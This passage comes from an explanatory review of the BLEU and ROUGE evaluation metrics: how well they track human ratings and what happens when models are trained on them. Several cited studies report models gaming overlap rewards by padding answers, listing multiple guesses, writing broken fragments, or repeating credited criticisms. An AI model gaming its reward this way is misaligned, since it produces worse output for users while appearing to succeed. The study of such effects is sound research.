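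Unmatched words can also be replaced without lowering the BLEU score. In the Miami sentence, "black" and "helicopters" could replace "when" and "taken". These variants are artificial, as Callison-Burch and colleagues acknowledge, and their number shrinks as a translation comes closer to a reference. Still, two translations with equal BLEU scores can differ greatly in quality even when nobody has tried to exploit the metric.

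High correlations with human judgement can hide this looseness. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined the 2019 results of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. They looked for outliers, systems that human raters had scored far above or below the rest. A very bad system usually gets a low score from both people and BLEU, and that one easy agreement can produce a high correlation whatever happens among the others. Removing the outliers changed BLEU's correlation with the human scores as follows:

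| Language pair | Systems | Outliers | Correlation, all systems | Correlation, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English–Finnish | 12 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The correlation stayed high for English–Finnish, and it rose for Gujarati–English because the outlier's BLEU score had been too high. The English–German result weakens the case for BLEU but doesn't refute it, since a correlation of 0.81 is still substantial. The gap between people and machines in BLEU's original validation probably raised the correlation there too, as outliers did for English–German.

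Researchers usually need a metric to tell whether a small gain is real, rather than to detect a terrible system. Mathur and colleagues compared every pair of systems within each language pair and found that a BLEU gain of 1 to 2 points, the size most papers report, matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. Even at 3 to 5 points, human ratings showed no significant difference for about a quarter of the system pairs.

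ROUGE has the same problem with small differences. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) used two sets of human judgements of CNN/Daily Mail summaries, SummEval (16 systems) and REALSumm (25 systems). They measured agreement between the metric and people with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two rankings order every pair of systems the same way, 0 if they agree no more often than chance, and −1 if they always disagree.

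| Pairs compared | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Pairs less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The average improvement that recent papers claimed on this dataset was also half a point. The estimates are uncertain because only about 24 pairs of SummEval systems were that close and the human judgements may be too few to separate such similar systems.

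Deutsch and colleagues note that ROUGE ranks systems correctly when their scores differ by 5 to 10 points, and that most of its overall correlation comes from these easy pairs. They therefore expect steady gains in ROUGE over several years to reflect better summaries, even if many individual gains are not real. One exception is that people preferred GPT-3 to BRIO despite BRIO's large lead on ROUGE, but GPT-3 was a different kind of system from those in the two datasets.

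The answer also depends on what people rate. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) compared ROUGE scores with human ratings of 13 systems' summaries of 100 articles. Correlations were weak on every quality rated for abstractive systems, which write their own sentences, but rank correlations were moderate for extractive systems, which copy sentences from the article.

### Outputs unlike those in the original tests

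A metric might work well on mediocre summaries and fail on good ones. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, raised this concern about the 2008 and 2009 human judgements from TAC, a series of shared evaluations. Researchers had long used these judgements to validate metrics, but most of the summaries judged were only average by 2019 standards.

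Peyrard had no human ratings of better summaries, so he compared metrics with each other. He generated about 160,000 summaries with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidates and keeps the best, using each of five metrics in turn as the target. He kept those that beat an older summariser, LexRank, on at least one metric. The correlation between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.53 on the summaries that people had rated and −0.19 on the high-scoring ones. If two metrics tend to rank the same summaries in opposite orders, at least one must be a poor guide to quality, though the comparison doesn't show which.

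Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, found a simpler explanation. They divided generated summaries into thirds by average score and measured agreement within each third. These are their results for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L:

| Summaries compared | TAC | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Lowest third | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Middle third | 0.32 | 0.52 |
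| Highest third | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Agreement dropped in each third, and for these two metrics it dropped least among the highest-scoring summaries. Summaries with similar scores are probably hard to rank at any level of quality. Peyrard's selection rule may also have lowered agreement, because it included summaries that did well on only one metric.

Mathur and colleagues similarly found no consistent sign that translation metrics worked worse for better systems across the full range of quality, though they thought the data too sparse to settle the question. Organisers of the 2019 translation competition had noticed that metrics' correlations with human scores sometimes fell sharply among the best systems. For German–English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems that people ranked second to fifth, but −1 for the top four. Replacing one system reversed the result, so four systems are too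 few to support any conclusion.

A change in the kind of system seems to matter more. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020), Bhandari, Gour and colleagues collected human scores for 11 extractive and 14 abstractive systems. ROUGE-2 tracked the human scores well within each group, even among the best few systems. When the researchers combined the groups, every metric they tested lost its correlation with the human scores among the top systems. The human scores may favor ROUGE, because annotators counted how many facts from the reference appeared in each summary and gave no credit for other useful content.

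Callison-Burch and colleagues had found a similar failure in translation. They compared Systran, which translated by hand-written rules, with statistical systems that learned from existing translations. They trained one statistical system on only 1/64 of the data to bring its BLEU score down to slightly above Systran's. Three judges then rated translations of 300 French sentences, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran. Systran's rules produced wording unlike that of the statistical systems, and BLEU could underestimate its quality without anyone optimising for the metric.

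### When only the rivals were tuned

The best-known failure of BLEU has two plausible explanations. In a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, seven entries translated Arabic into English. Human judges ranked one entry first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. BLEU scores explained only 14% of the variation in ratings of how much meaning the translations preserved, compared with 87% when that entry was excluded.

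English speakers who couldn't read the Arabic produced the winning entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result. In one sentence they wrote that an Iranian minister "will not attend" a conference, where a reference had "would boycott". Judges gave the sentence 5 and 4 out of 5 for meaning. The system ranked second by BLEU garbled the same passage and received 3 and 2, although it matched slightly more single words.

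The edited entry was therefore a new kind of output, which could explain its low rank even if nobody had optimised for BLEU. But the other six entries were all statistical systems, and most of their developers had tuned them to maximise BLEU. Tuning may have raised their scores more than their quality. That would be Goodhart's law, but it would apply to the rivals' high scores, not to the edited entry's low one. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would have to compare the edited entry with versions of the same rivals not tuned to BLEU.

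## What happens when a system is trained or selected to raise its BLEU or ROUGE score?

The score usually goes up, but in experiments before 2021 human ratings often didn't. Since 2025, researchers have trained large language models with BLEU as the reward and had better results, while other overlap rewards have led to padded or poorer answers. The results seem to depend largely on whether the reward penalizes extra words and on how good the references are.

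### Two ways to raise a score

Best-of-n selection leaves the system unchanged. The system writes n outputs for the same input, and the evaluator keeps the one with the highest score. BLEU and ROUGE need a reference, so this works only on inputs that already have one. A translation service could not use it on a customer's new document, but researchers can use it to increase the pressure on a metric by raising n. The selected text also stays fairly close to what the system normally writes. If the system writes a particular text with probability p, the chance of finding it among n samples is at most np. A garbled summary that turns up once in a million outputs has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected when n is 100.

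Reinforcement learning changes the system itself. The system writes outputs, the metric scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Many recent studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. An answer with reward R has the advantage

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage. Four answers with BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 have advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Four answers with scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 have the same advantages, so a trivial difference in wording can carry as much weight as a large difference in content. Most versions also include a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

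### What the arithmetic predicts

The break-even match rates give a prediction for length:

| Reward | When an added word raises the reward | Expected effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Whenever it matches something not yet covered | Outputs grow until something else stops them |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | When its chance of matching is more than half the current F1 | Outputs grow long if scores are low, less so if scores are high |
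| BLEU | Almost always below the reference length, and above it only if it matches about as well as the existing text | Outputs approach the reference length |

For example, adding words that each have a 30% chance of matching would on average raise an F1 of 0.40 but lower one of 0.70.

For variety, the linearity argument predicts that training will concentrate a system on its highest-scoring wording. The penalty for leaving the starting model slows this down. If the penalty has weight β and the starting model gives answer y the probability p<sub>0</sub>(y), the ideal result of training is

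p(y) ∝ p<sub>0</sub>(y) × e<sup>s(y)/β</sup>

where s(y) is the answer's average score. Take the earlier example of three valid wordings that people use 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, with each wording's score equal to its chance of matching. A system that starts with the human proportions would end up using the commonest wording 62% of the time if β is 0.5, and 91% of the time if β is 0.1.

Best-of-n selection doesn't have to narrow the wording in this way, because the evaluator compares the samples with a particular reference. With enough samples, the selected one matches that reference's wording, so the selected samples vary as much as the references do. A trained system can't adapt to each reference, because it has to write its answer without seeing the reference.

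### Early experiments

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the use of overlap metrics as rewards in translation, captioning and summarisation. Researchers had been training systems to predict the next word of a reference but testing them with BLEU or ROUGE, and rewarding the test score directly seemed a natural way to fix this mismatch. Some systems trained this way learned to write text that scored well but wasn't fluent.

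*Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2012) examines a tuning method that compares pairs of candidate translations and adjusts the system to favour the one with the higher score. This method needs a score for each sentence, but ordinary BLEU is zero for any sentence without a four-word match. BLEU+1 avoids the zeros by adding one to the counts for longer n-grams, which helps short outputs most. A five-word output with no four-word match gets a four-word precision of 1/3 instead of 0, while a 20-word output gets only 1/18. The brevity penalty did not change, so it no longer balanced the precisions, and the tuned systems produced translations that were too short.

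Scoring sentences separately also made outputs the wrong length, and tuning on BLEU for the whole set of sentences corrected this. Fixes such as smoothing the brevity penalty raised BLEU by 0.65 and 0.37 points on two Arabic–English datasets. Reinforcement learning also generally scores outputs one at a time, so systems trained this way on BLEU lose the pooling across sentences that the original metric relied on.

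Google's translation team used a different reward in 2016. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues rewarded the smaller of precision and recall, calculated over n-grams of one to four words. For single words this is

min(m/c, m/r) = m / max(c, r)

so padding beyond the reference length lowers the reward. On English–French, the training raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters scored 500 translations from 0 to 6 and gave an average of 4.46 before the training and 4.44 after it. Human translations scored 4.82, so there was still room to improve. The team suggested that 500 sentences might be too few to detect such a small gain, or that BLEU didn't match quality as people perceived it. Both are plausible, and the result shows an absence of measurable benefit more than it shows harm. On English–German, the same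 training left even BLEU slightly lower, at 24.60 against 24.67.

The harm is much clearer in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, which Paulus, Xiong and Socher published in 2017. They trained one summariser to predict the words of CNN/Daily Mail references, another to maximise ROUGE-L, and a third on both objectives. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

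| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the reference | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The summariser trained only on ROUGE had the highest scores and by far the worst readability. Its summaries often ended in short, broken-off sentences. A fragment can contain several matching words, and ROUGE-L doesn't require those words to form a sentence. The combined objective raised both ROUGE and the human ratings, presumably because predicting whole references kept the language fluent.

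In 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues compared ROUGE with reward models in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. They used each to select the highest-scoring of n summaries of the same Reddit post, then asked people to judge the selected summaries. As n rose, the summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a substantially lower quality, than those selected by a reward model. ROUGE agreed with human choices about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained on references, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a model trained on human feedback. Reward models also had a limit, since training too hard against one eventually made the summaries worse.

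### BLEU as a guide to chat users' preferences

Five years later, BLEU did much better on a similar test. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used conversations from Chatbot Arena in which a user had compared answers from two models. After the researchers removed ties, very short texts and texts over 512 tokens, and filtered further, 889 comparisons remained. Nine language models wrote references for the same prompts. For each comparison, the researchers checked whether the user had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

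| Method of choosing an answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| The longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The paper gives 75.6% for the largest reward model in its introduction and 77.6% in its results. The higher figure seems more likely, since the lower one would place this model below a smaller related one. If the higher figure is right, BLEU trails the largest model by 3.4 points instead of 1.4. BLEU still beats choosing the longer answer by about nine points, or roughly 80 comparisons, so length alone can't explain its agreement with users.

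Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. A single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o brought it above 72%, while the weakest model's references did worse than the length rule. Agreement generally rose as the researchers added references, but some of the improvement could reflect better references rather than more of them, because the set of four included one by Claude and the sets of two and three did not.

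BLEU agreed with users less often as the difference in length between the references and the answers grew, with a correlation of −0.78. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers on average, and Claude's 1.6 times. Chang and colleagues suggest that the growing number of unmatched n-grams hides the differences between answers. The brevity penalty offers a more specific explanation. Making an answer 10% longer multiplies its brevity penalty factor by about 1.5 when the reference is 4.5 times as long, compared with 1.16 when the reference is 1.6 times as long. With very long references, BLEU therefore behaves more like the rule of choosing the longer answer. Having several references reduces this problem, because the penalty uses the one closest in length.

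The researchers also tested the two parts of BLEU separately. Neither n-gram precision nor the brevity penalty matched users' judgements well. This would be expected if precision favours short, safe answers and the penalty favours length regardless of content.

Matching words can reflect quality. In one example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The reference gave 6.1 billion under a heading for each language. The answer with the higher BLEU score also labelled the two languages and included the figure 6.1. On a larger sample of about 18,000 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent answers can look very different.

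### Models trained on BLEU

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They started with two Qwen models and one Llama model that hadn't gone through their developers' final training for chat. For each model, they kept the 5,000 prompts from a pool of 50,000 on which it had the lowest BLEU scores before this training. People wrote about 45% of the references in the pool, and language models wrote the rest. Each model went through its prompts once, writing eight answers of up to 512 tokens to each.

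For comparison, the researchers trained some models with the smaller reward model and others by imitation, in which a model learns to predict each word of the references. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored all the models on four benchmarks, and the table shows the averages.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitation, one pass | Imitation, as many steps as GRPO | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
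| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved the larger Qwen almost as much as training with the reward model did, improved Llama slightly more, and gave the smaller Qwen about 60% of the reward model's gain. The gains came from the scores and not just from extra training, because random rewards added only one point for the larger Qwen and lowered the smaller one's average by more than four points.

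The BLEU reward did less well against imitation, which beat it on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama when run for as many steps as GRPO. Much of what the models learned from the BLEU reward could therefore come from good references, which a simpler method can also use. Chang and colleagues point out that the two methods work too differently for any comparison to be entirely fair.

Two people also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen models. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator strictly preferred the answer from the model trained with a reward model in 47.5% of cases. Both annotators co-authored the paper, but they hadn't set up the comparison and didn't know which model had written which answer. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.34 on the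 63 pairs where both had a preference (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The results are consistent with the claim of rough equality, but also with a modest difference either way.

An outside test was less favourable. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compared the released BLEU-trained Llama with its own model, which was trained from the same base with a reward model. The BLEU-trained model scored about 13 points lower on average across chat and creative writing benchmarks. Other differences in training could explain part of the gap, because the test compared two finished models rather than repeating the experiment with only the reward changed. Still, the result suggests that the close match in the original study may not hold against stronger reward-model training.

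### Did training on BLEU reduce variety?

A reward for matching one reference might be expected to do most damage to creative writing, where many different answers are good. Chang and colleagues looked at the creative tasks in one benchmark, and measured the length of answers and the share of repeated words and short phrases across all four:

| Model and training | Creative score | Average tokens | Repetition |
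|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | 67.2 | 554 | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BLEU | 66.7 | 686 | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 60.4 | 947 | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reward model | 61.5 | 701 | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, BLEU | 58.4 | 922 | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, imitation | 54.1 | 1,260 | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | 63.3 | 764 | 16.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BLEU | 66.4 | 578 | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 66.8 | 675 | 17.4% |

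BLEU training raised the creative scores of all three models and didn't produce the runaway length expected from a recall reward. But the BLEU-trained models repeated themselves more than those trained with the reward model. Longer texts usually contain more repetition, which may explain this for the two Qwen models. Length can't explain the result for Llama, whose BLEU-trained version had the shortest answers and the highest repetition rate of the three.

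None of these figures measures diversity across outputs. The benchmarks used a setting that always picks the most probable next word, and the judge received only one answer per prompt. To test the prediction about variety, an evaluator would have to generate several answers to each prompt before and after training.

There is some indirect evidence of narrowing. After BLEU training, 52% of the smaller Qwen's answers and 27% of the larger one's began with "Certainly!". The word appeared in fewer than 1% of the references, so it could hardly have earned many matches. After training with the reward model, 71% and 35% of answers began with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a tendency already present in Qwen. If so, GRPO narrowed the openings with both rewards. Wang and Chan's captioning models also used a smaller vocabulary after training on CIDEr, but they were much smaller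 models and worked from pictures.

Training on BLEU did not make answers less accurate. On two datasets of questions that call for long answers, the larger Qwen scored higher for factual support after BLEU training than after reward-model training (89.0 against 87.0, and 54.2 against 50.5). On a third dataset, of questions that mostly need short answers, the scores were almost equal. The BLEU-trained model's answers to those questions were about half as long, and web searches supported 64% of their claims, against 56% for the model trained with the reward model. This measure does not cover whether the claims answer the question.

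### Rewards that make answers longer

Models rewarded for recall have learned to write longer answers, as the arithmetic predicts. In *MaskSearch*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions using a search tool. One version of the reward was the share of the reference answer's tokens that appeared in the model's answer. With this reward, the model learned to add large amounts of irrelevant information, which made its answers much longer. An LLM judge rated them well below those of models trained on other rewards.

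The researchers next subtracted a penalty for length:

penalty = 0.2 × log<sub>2</sub>(answer length / (8 × reference length))

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.8. The answers became much shorter, but the model found another way to score by listing several possible answers. The formula shows why this was possible. An answer can be eight times as long as the reference before it loses anything, so a model unsure of a two-word name has room for eight two-word guesses. At 16 times the reference length the penalty is still only 0.2.

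In their last version, Wu and colleagues rewarded answers that an LLM judge considered consistent with the reference. This version beat the recall reward by 34.7 points and the penalised one by 19.5 on the judge's measure. Qwen2.5-72B supplied both the reward and the final assessment, so these margins probably overstate the advantage. The padding and the lists are easier to verify because they are visible in the answers.

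Lists of guesses also appeared in a study of emotion recognition. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. The reward treated synonyms as one emotion, so an extra synonym cost nothing, and each additional word was another chance to match a human label. The model responded with long lists. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a factor that fell as the list grew beyond the number of human labels:

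| Factor for y labels and a longer list of o words | Factor when y = 3 and o = 5 | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 68.39 |
| log y / log o | 0.68 | 68.05 |
| y / o | 0.60 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (o − y + 1) | 0.33 | 67.60 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, and each lowered the score by less than one point. The strictest also made the reward deteriorate during training, so Lian and colleagues recommend the two milder ones. Part of the lost score was probably credit for lucky guesses, and if so, losing it did no harm. The penalties worked better here than in the search study, perhaps because they applied from the first surplus word.

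F1 is harder to exploit than recall, but some ways of counting matches can remove that advantage. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to criticise pairs of answers before choosing the better one. The reward depended partly on how well their criticisms matched people's. When the reward used recall, the model wrote far too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse even as its reward rose.

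The researchers switched to F1, which worked well at first. After extended training, though, the responses became extremely long because the model was repeating identical criticisms. Another language model was doing the matching and apparently gave credit for the repeats, so the researchers had to instruct it to check for them. In BLEU and ROUGE, clipping prevents a system from earning extra credit this way.

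### Which reward produces which scores

Training on a metric may raise that metric without helping much on similar ones. Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, trained the same 2-billion-parameter speech model on five different rewards. The task was to answer questions about recordings from audiobooks. METEOR, one of the rewards, is an overlap metric that gives recall more weight than precision. Here are four of the five:

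| Reward | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 44.90 | 68.56 | 64.88 | 68.48 |
| ROUGE-1 | 38.81 | 68.87 | 64.76 | 60.65 |
| ROUGE-L | 37.95 | 68.68 | 65.44 | 59.27 |
| METEOR | 37.69 | 66.99 | 62.63 | 70.25 |

Training on each metric produced the highest score on that metric. The ROUGE-trained models scored barely higher on ROUGE than the BLEU-trained model, but six or seven points lower on BLEU and eight or nine lower on METEOR. Shorter answers would explain this pattern, since they would incur BLEU's brevity penalty and reduce recall while leaving F1 about the same. Longer answers would fit the METEOR-trained model's results. The study doesn't report answer lengths, so both explanations are guesses.

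Elmakies and colleagues also found that training with a BLEU reward beat imitation on every metric in the study, for both question answering and English–German speech translation. For an 8-billion-parameter model, imitation lowered translation BLEU from 32.5 to 31.6, while the BLEU reward raised it to 35.1. Every metric compares the output with a reference, and nobody rated the answers, so the study shows that the method moves outputs closer to references but not whether listeners would find them better.

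### Conditions for success

The most direct counter-example to BLEUBERI comes from a team that included its lead author. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, used ROUGE-L as the reward for two Qwen models. The references were long answers from Reddit, an older OpenAI model and web documents. GPT-4 rated answers to new prompts from 1 to 5:

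| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| Imitation | 2.57 | 2.59 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| Small reward model trained on human ratings | 3.74 | 3.98 |

Training on ROUGE-L made both models worse. These models had already completed their developers' chat training, so they probably wrote better answers than many of the references. Training them to imitate the references harmed them even more, which supports this explanation. In BLEUBERI, where the starting models were less polished, both imitation and the overlap reward helped. A developer could therefore use a short trial of imitation to check whether the references are worse than what the model already writes. However, the 8-billion-parameter speech model is an exception to this pattern, and the two studies used different metrics.

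The length of the references can decide the outcome even when a strong model wrote them. Chang and colleagues retrained the larger Qwen on its 1,000 hardest prompts, each time with references from a different source:

| Source of references | Average length in tokens | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 34.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 300 | 42.4 |
| o4-mini | 400 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 41.2 |
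| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 670 | 34.6 |

Gemini was among the strongest of these models, yet its references produced almost no overall improvement. Training answers could not exceed 512 tokens, which is shorter than a typical Gemini reference, so the brevity penalty may have taught the model to write up to that limit. Training with the original mixed references gave the best result, 45.3, and using five references per prompt gave 44.2.

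The choice of prompts also mattered. Training on 1,000 prompts where the starting model already had high BLEU scores left the average at 33.4, slightly below where it began, while training on the lowest-scoring prompts raised it to 45.3. When a model's answers are already close to the reference, the remaining differences may be mostly in wording, and GRPO gives these as much weight as differences in substance. On harder prompts, a higher BLEU score is more likely to mean that the model has followed the instruction at all. For example, before training, the model's answer to a request for headlines about bio-energy contained computer code about baskets of fruit.

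Some restraint on the training also seems necessary. Elmakies and colleagues found that removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model made training unstable, especially on larger datasets. Paulus and colleagues needed the second objective to keep summaries readable. BLEUBERI made only one pass through 5,000 prompts, whereas the repeated criticisms in the study by Wang and colleagues appeared late in a long run. The good results with BLEU are therefore weak evidence of what would happen under much heavier optimisation.

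BLEU can also restrain a model trained on another reward. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to translate video subtitles, using a reward model that distinguished strong translations from weak ones with 99.5% accuracy. As training continued, the reward model's scores kept improving, while GPT-4o's ratings rose at first and then fell. The translator had learned to add content that wasn't in the source. The researchers then updated the reward model as the translator changed and trained it to predict BLEU as well. Part of the reward now depended on predicted word overlap with a good translation, and an invented sentence, however convincing, would probably have few matching words.

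## Do more references, length corrections or newer metrics solve the problem?

Each remedy solves part of the problem. Extra references recover some of the matches that a system loses by wording things differently. Length corrections remove some of the score differences that come from length alone, and newer metrics give credit for synonyms. But a length correction depends on an assumption about the right length, and several of the newer metrics also give longer texts lower scores.

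### More references

Papineni and colleagues scored the same human translation against two references and then against four. BLEU rose from 0.2571 to 0.3468, a gain of 35%. Evaluators therefore can't compare BLEU scores computed with different numbers of references. The number of references may affect rankings less. When the researchers kept only one randomly chosen reference for each news story, their five systems stayed in the same order.

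Even four references contain few of the valid ways to write a sentence. A sentence with 15 places where the writer can choose among four phrasings has 4<sup>15</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, possible wordings. Real choices are not independent of each other, but Dreyer and Marcu (2012) still concluded in *HyTER* that naturally occurring sentences have billions of correct translations. They built a tool that lets annotators record alternative phrasings compactly.

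BLEU matches phrases rather than whole sentences, so a few references cover more than these numbers suggest, but long phrases are still hard to cover. If a word has four equally common options, one reference contains the output's choice 25% of the time, and at least one of four references contains it 68% of the time. For a phrase with two such words, the figures fall to 6% and 23%, because both choices must appear together in the same reference.

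Nor does each extra reference reduce the disadvantage of varied wording. In the earlier example, people choose among three valid wordings 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The table shows how often an output matches at least one reference:

| References | Always the commonest wording | Wordings in human proportions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
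| 4 | 94% | 81% | 12 points |
| 10 | 100% | 97% | 3 points |

The gap is wider with two references than with one, because the second reference is more likely to contain the most common wording than any other, whether or not the first one did. The gap closes only once the references also include the rarer wordings.

Extra references also help long outputs, because an output can match words from all of them. A 40-word output can have a unigram precision of at most 0.50 against one 20-word reference, but up to 0.75 against two 20-word references that share half their words. Some of this credit is undeserved, as with Papineni and colleagues' bad translation "I always invariably perpetually do", which has perfect unigram precision against its three references. Its precision drops only for longer n-grams.

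### Paraphrased references

If all the references share a style, adding more of them doesn't help a system that writes differently. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) argues that translation references usually do share a style. Human translators tend to keep the word order and sentence structure of the source, a style linguists call translationese. A machine translation that does the same matches the references more often than one that reads naturally.

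The researchers asked linguists to paraphrase existing German references as much as possible without changing the meaning. One headline in the test set reads "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The ordinary German translation follows the English clause by clause, while one paraphrase says that the problems in Harlem's churches are silencing the bells of St. Martin.

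Freitag and colleagues then scored the 22 English–German systems from the 2019 WMT competition against several sets of references and compared the rankings with human ratings:

| References used for BLEU | Kendall's τ with human ranking |
|---|---|
| Original WMT reference | 0.72 |
| Additional ordinary reference | 0.76 |
| Both ordinary references | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase of the WMT reference | 0.79 |
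| Both paraphrases | 0.79 |
| All four | 0.75 |

A single paraphrased reference did better than all four references together. With 22 systems there are 231 pairs, so the rise in τ from 0.72 to 0.79 means BLEU ordered about eight more pairs correctly. The gain was modest over the full set but larger among the best systems. The system that people rated highest came sixth of the top seven with the original reference and first with the paraphrase. On the 2018 English–German systems, τ rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

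Every system scored lower against the paraphrases. The top system fell from 43.6 to 15.1 BLEU, mostly because it lost matches on stock phrases. Its most frequent four-token match with the ordinary reference was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. Its most frequent matches with the paraphrase, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake", carried more content. Adding paraphrases to the ordinary references achieved so little because most of the matches they produced were ones the system already had.

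A further test compared three versions of a translation system. The standard version learned only from existing translations. The second added a model that rewrites the output to sound more natural. The third also trained on German text that a machine had translated back into English, a method called back-translation.

| System | Human rating | BLEU, original reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
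|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With rewriting | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the original reference, BLEU gave its highest score to the system people liked least. When scored against the paraphrase, all three systems ranked in the order people preferred, though adjacent systems differed by only 0.2 points, which is too little to rely on for a single comparison. Raters also judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the original references (81.8 against 85.3), so the most accurate reference isn't necessarily the most useful for scoring.

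Better references can also help with summaries. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review of evaluation metrics by Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), describes a study of GPT-3's news summaries in which ROUGE-L agreed better with faithfulness ratings when references written by freelance writers replaced the standard ones. Language models can also supply references, as in the BLEUBERI experiments. Neither approach removes the effect of length, because a single paraphrased reference limits a long output's score as much as any other reference of the same length.

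### Correcting for length

A length correction adjusts the score and leaves the references unchanged. In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) first measured how strongly length affects 14 summarisation metrics. They used three models' summaries of news articles, how-to guides and Reddit posts, and held the source and reference lengths constant.

Longer summaries might score higher because they are better. To separate the two effects, the researchers shuffled the summaries so that each one faced a reference for some other text. Any remaining link between length and score could hardly reflect quality. The table shows the predicted change, on a scale of 0 to 100, when a summary moves up the length ranking by ten percentiles:

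| Metric | News | How-to guides | Reddit | News, shuffled | How-to guides, shuffled | Reddit, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.72 | 1.43 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.26 | −1.10 | −0.42 | −1.05 | −1.12 |

For ROUGE-1, at least 60% of the effect remained after the shuffling on every dataset. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, random sentences also scored higher on ROUGE as they got longer. BERTScore, which compares meanings, fell as length increased on all three shuffled datasets.

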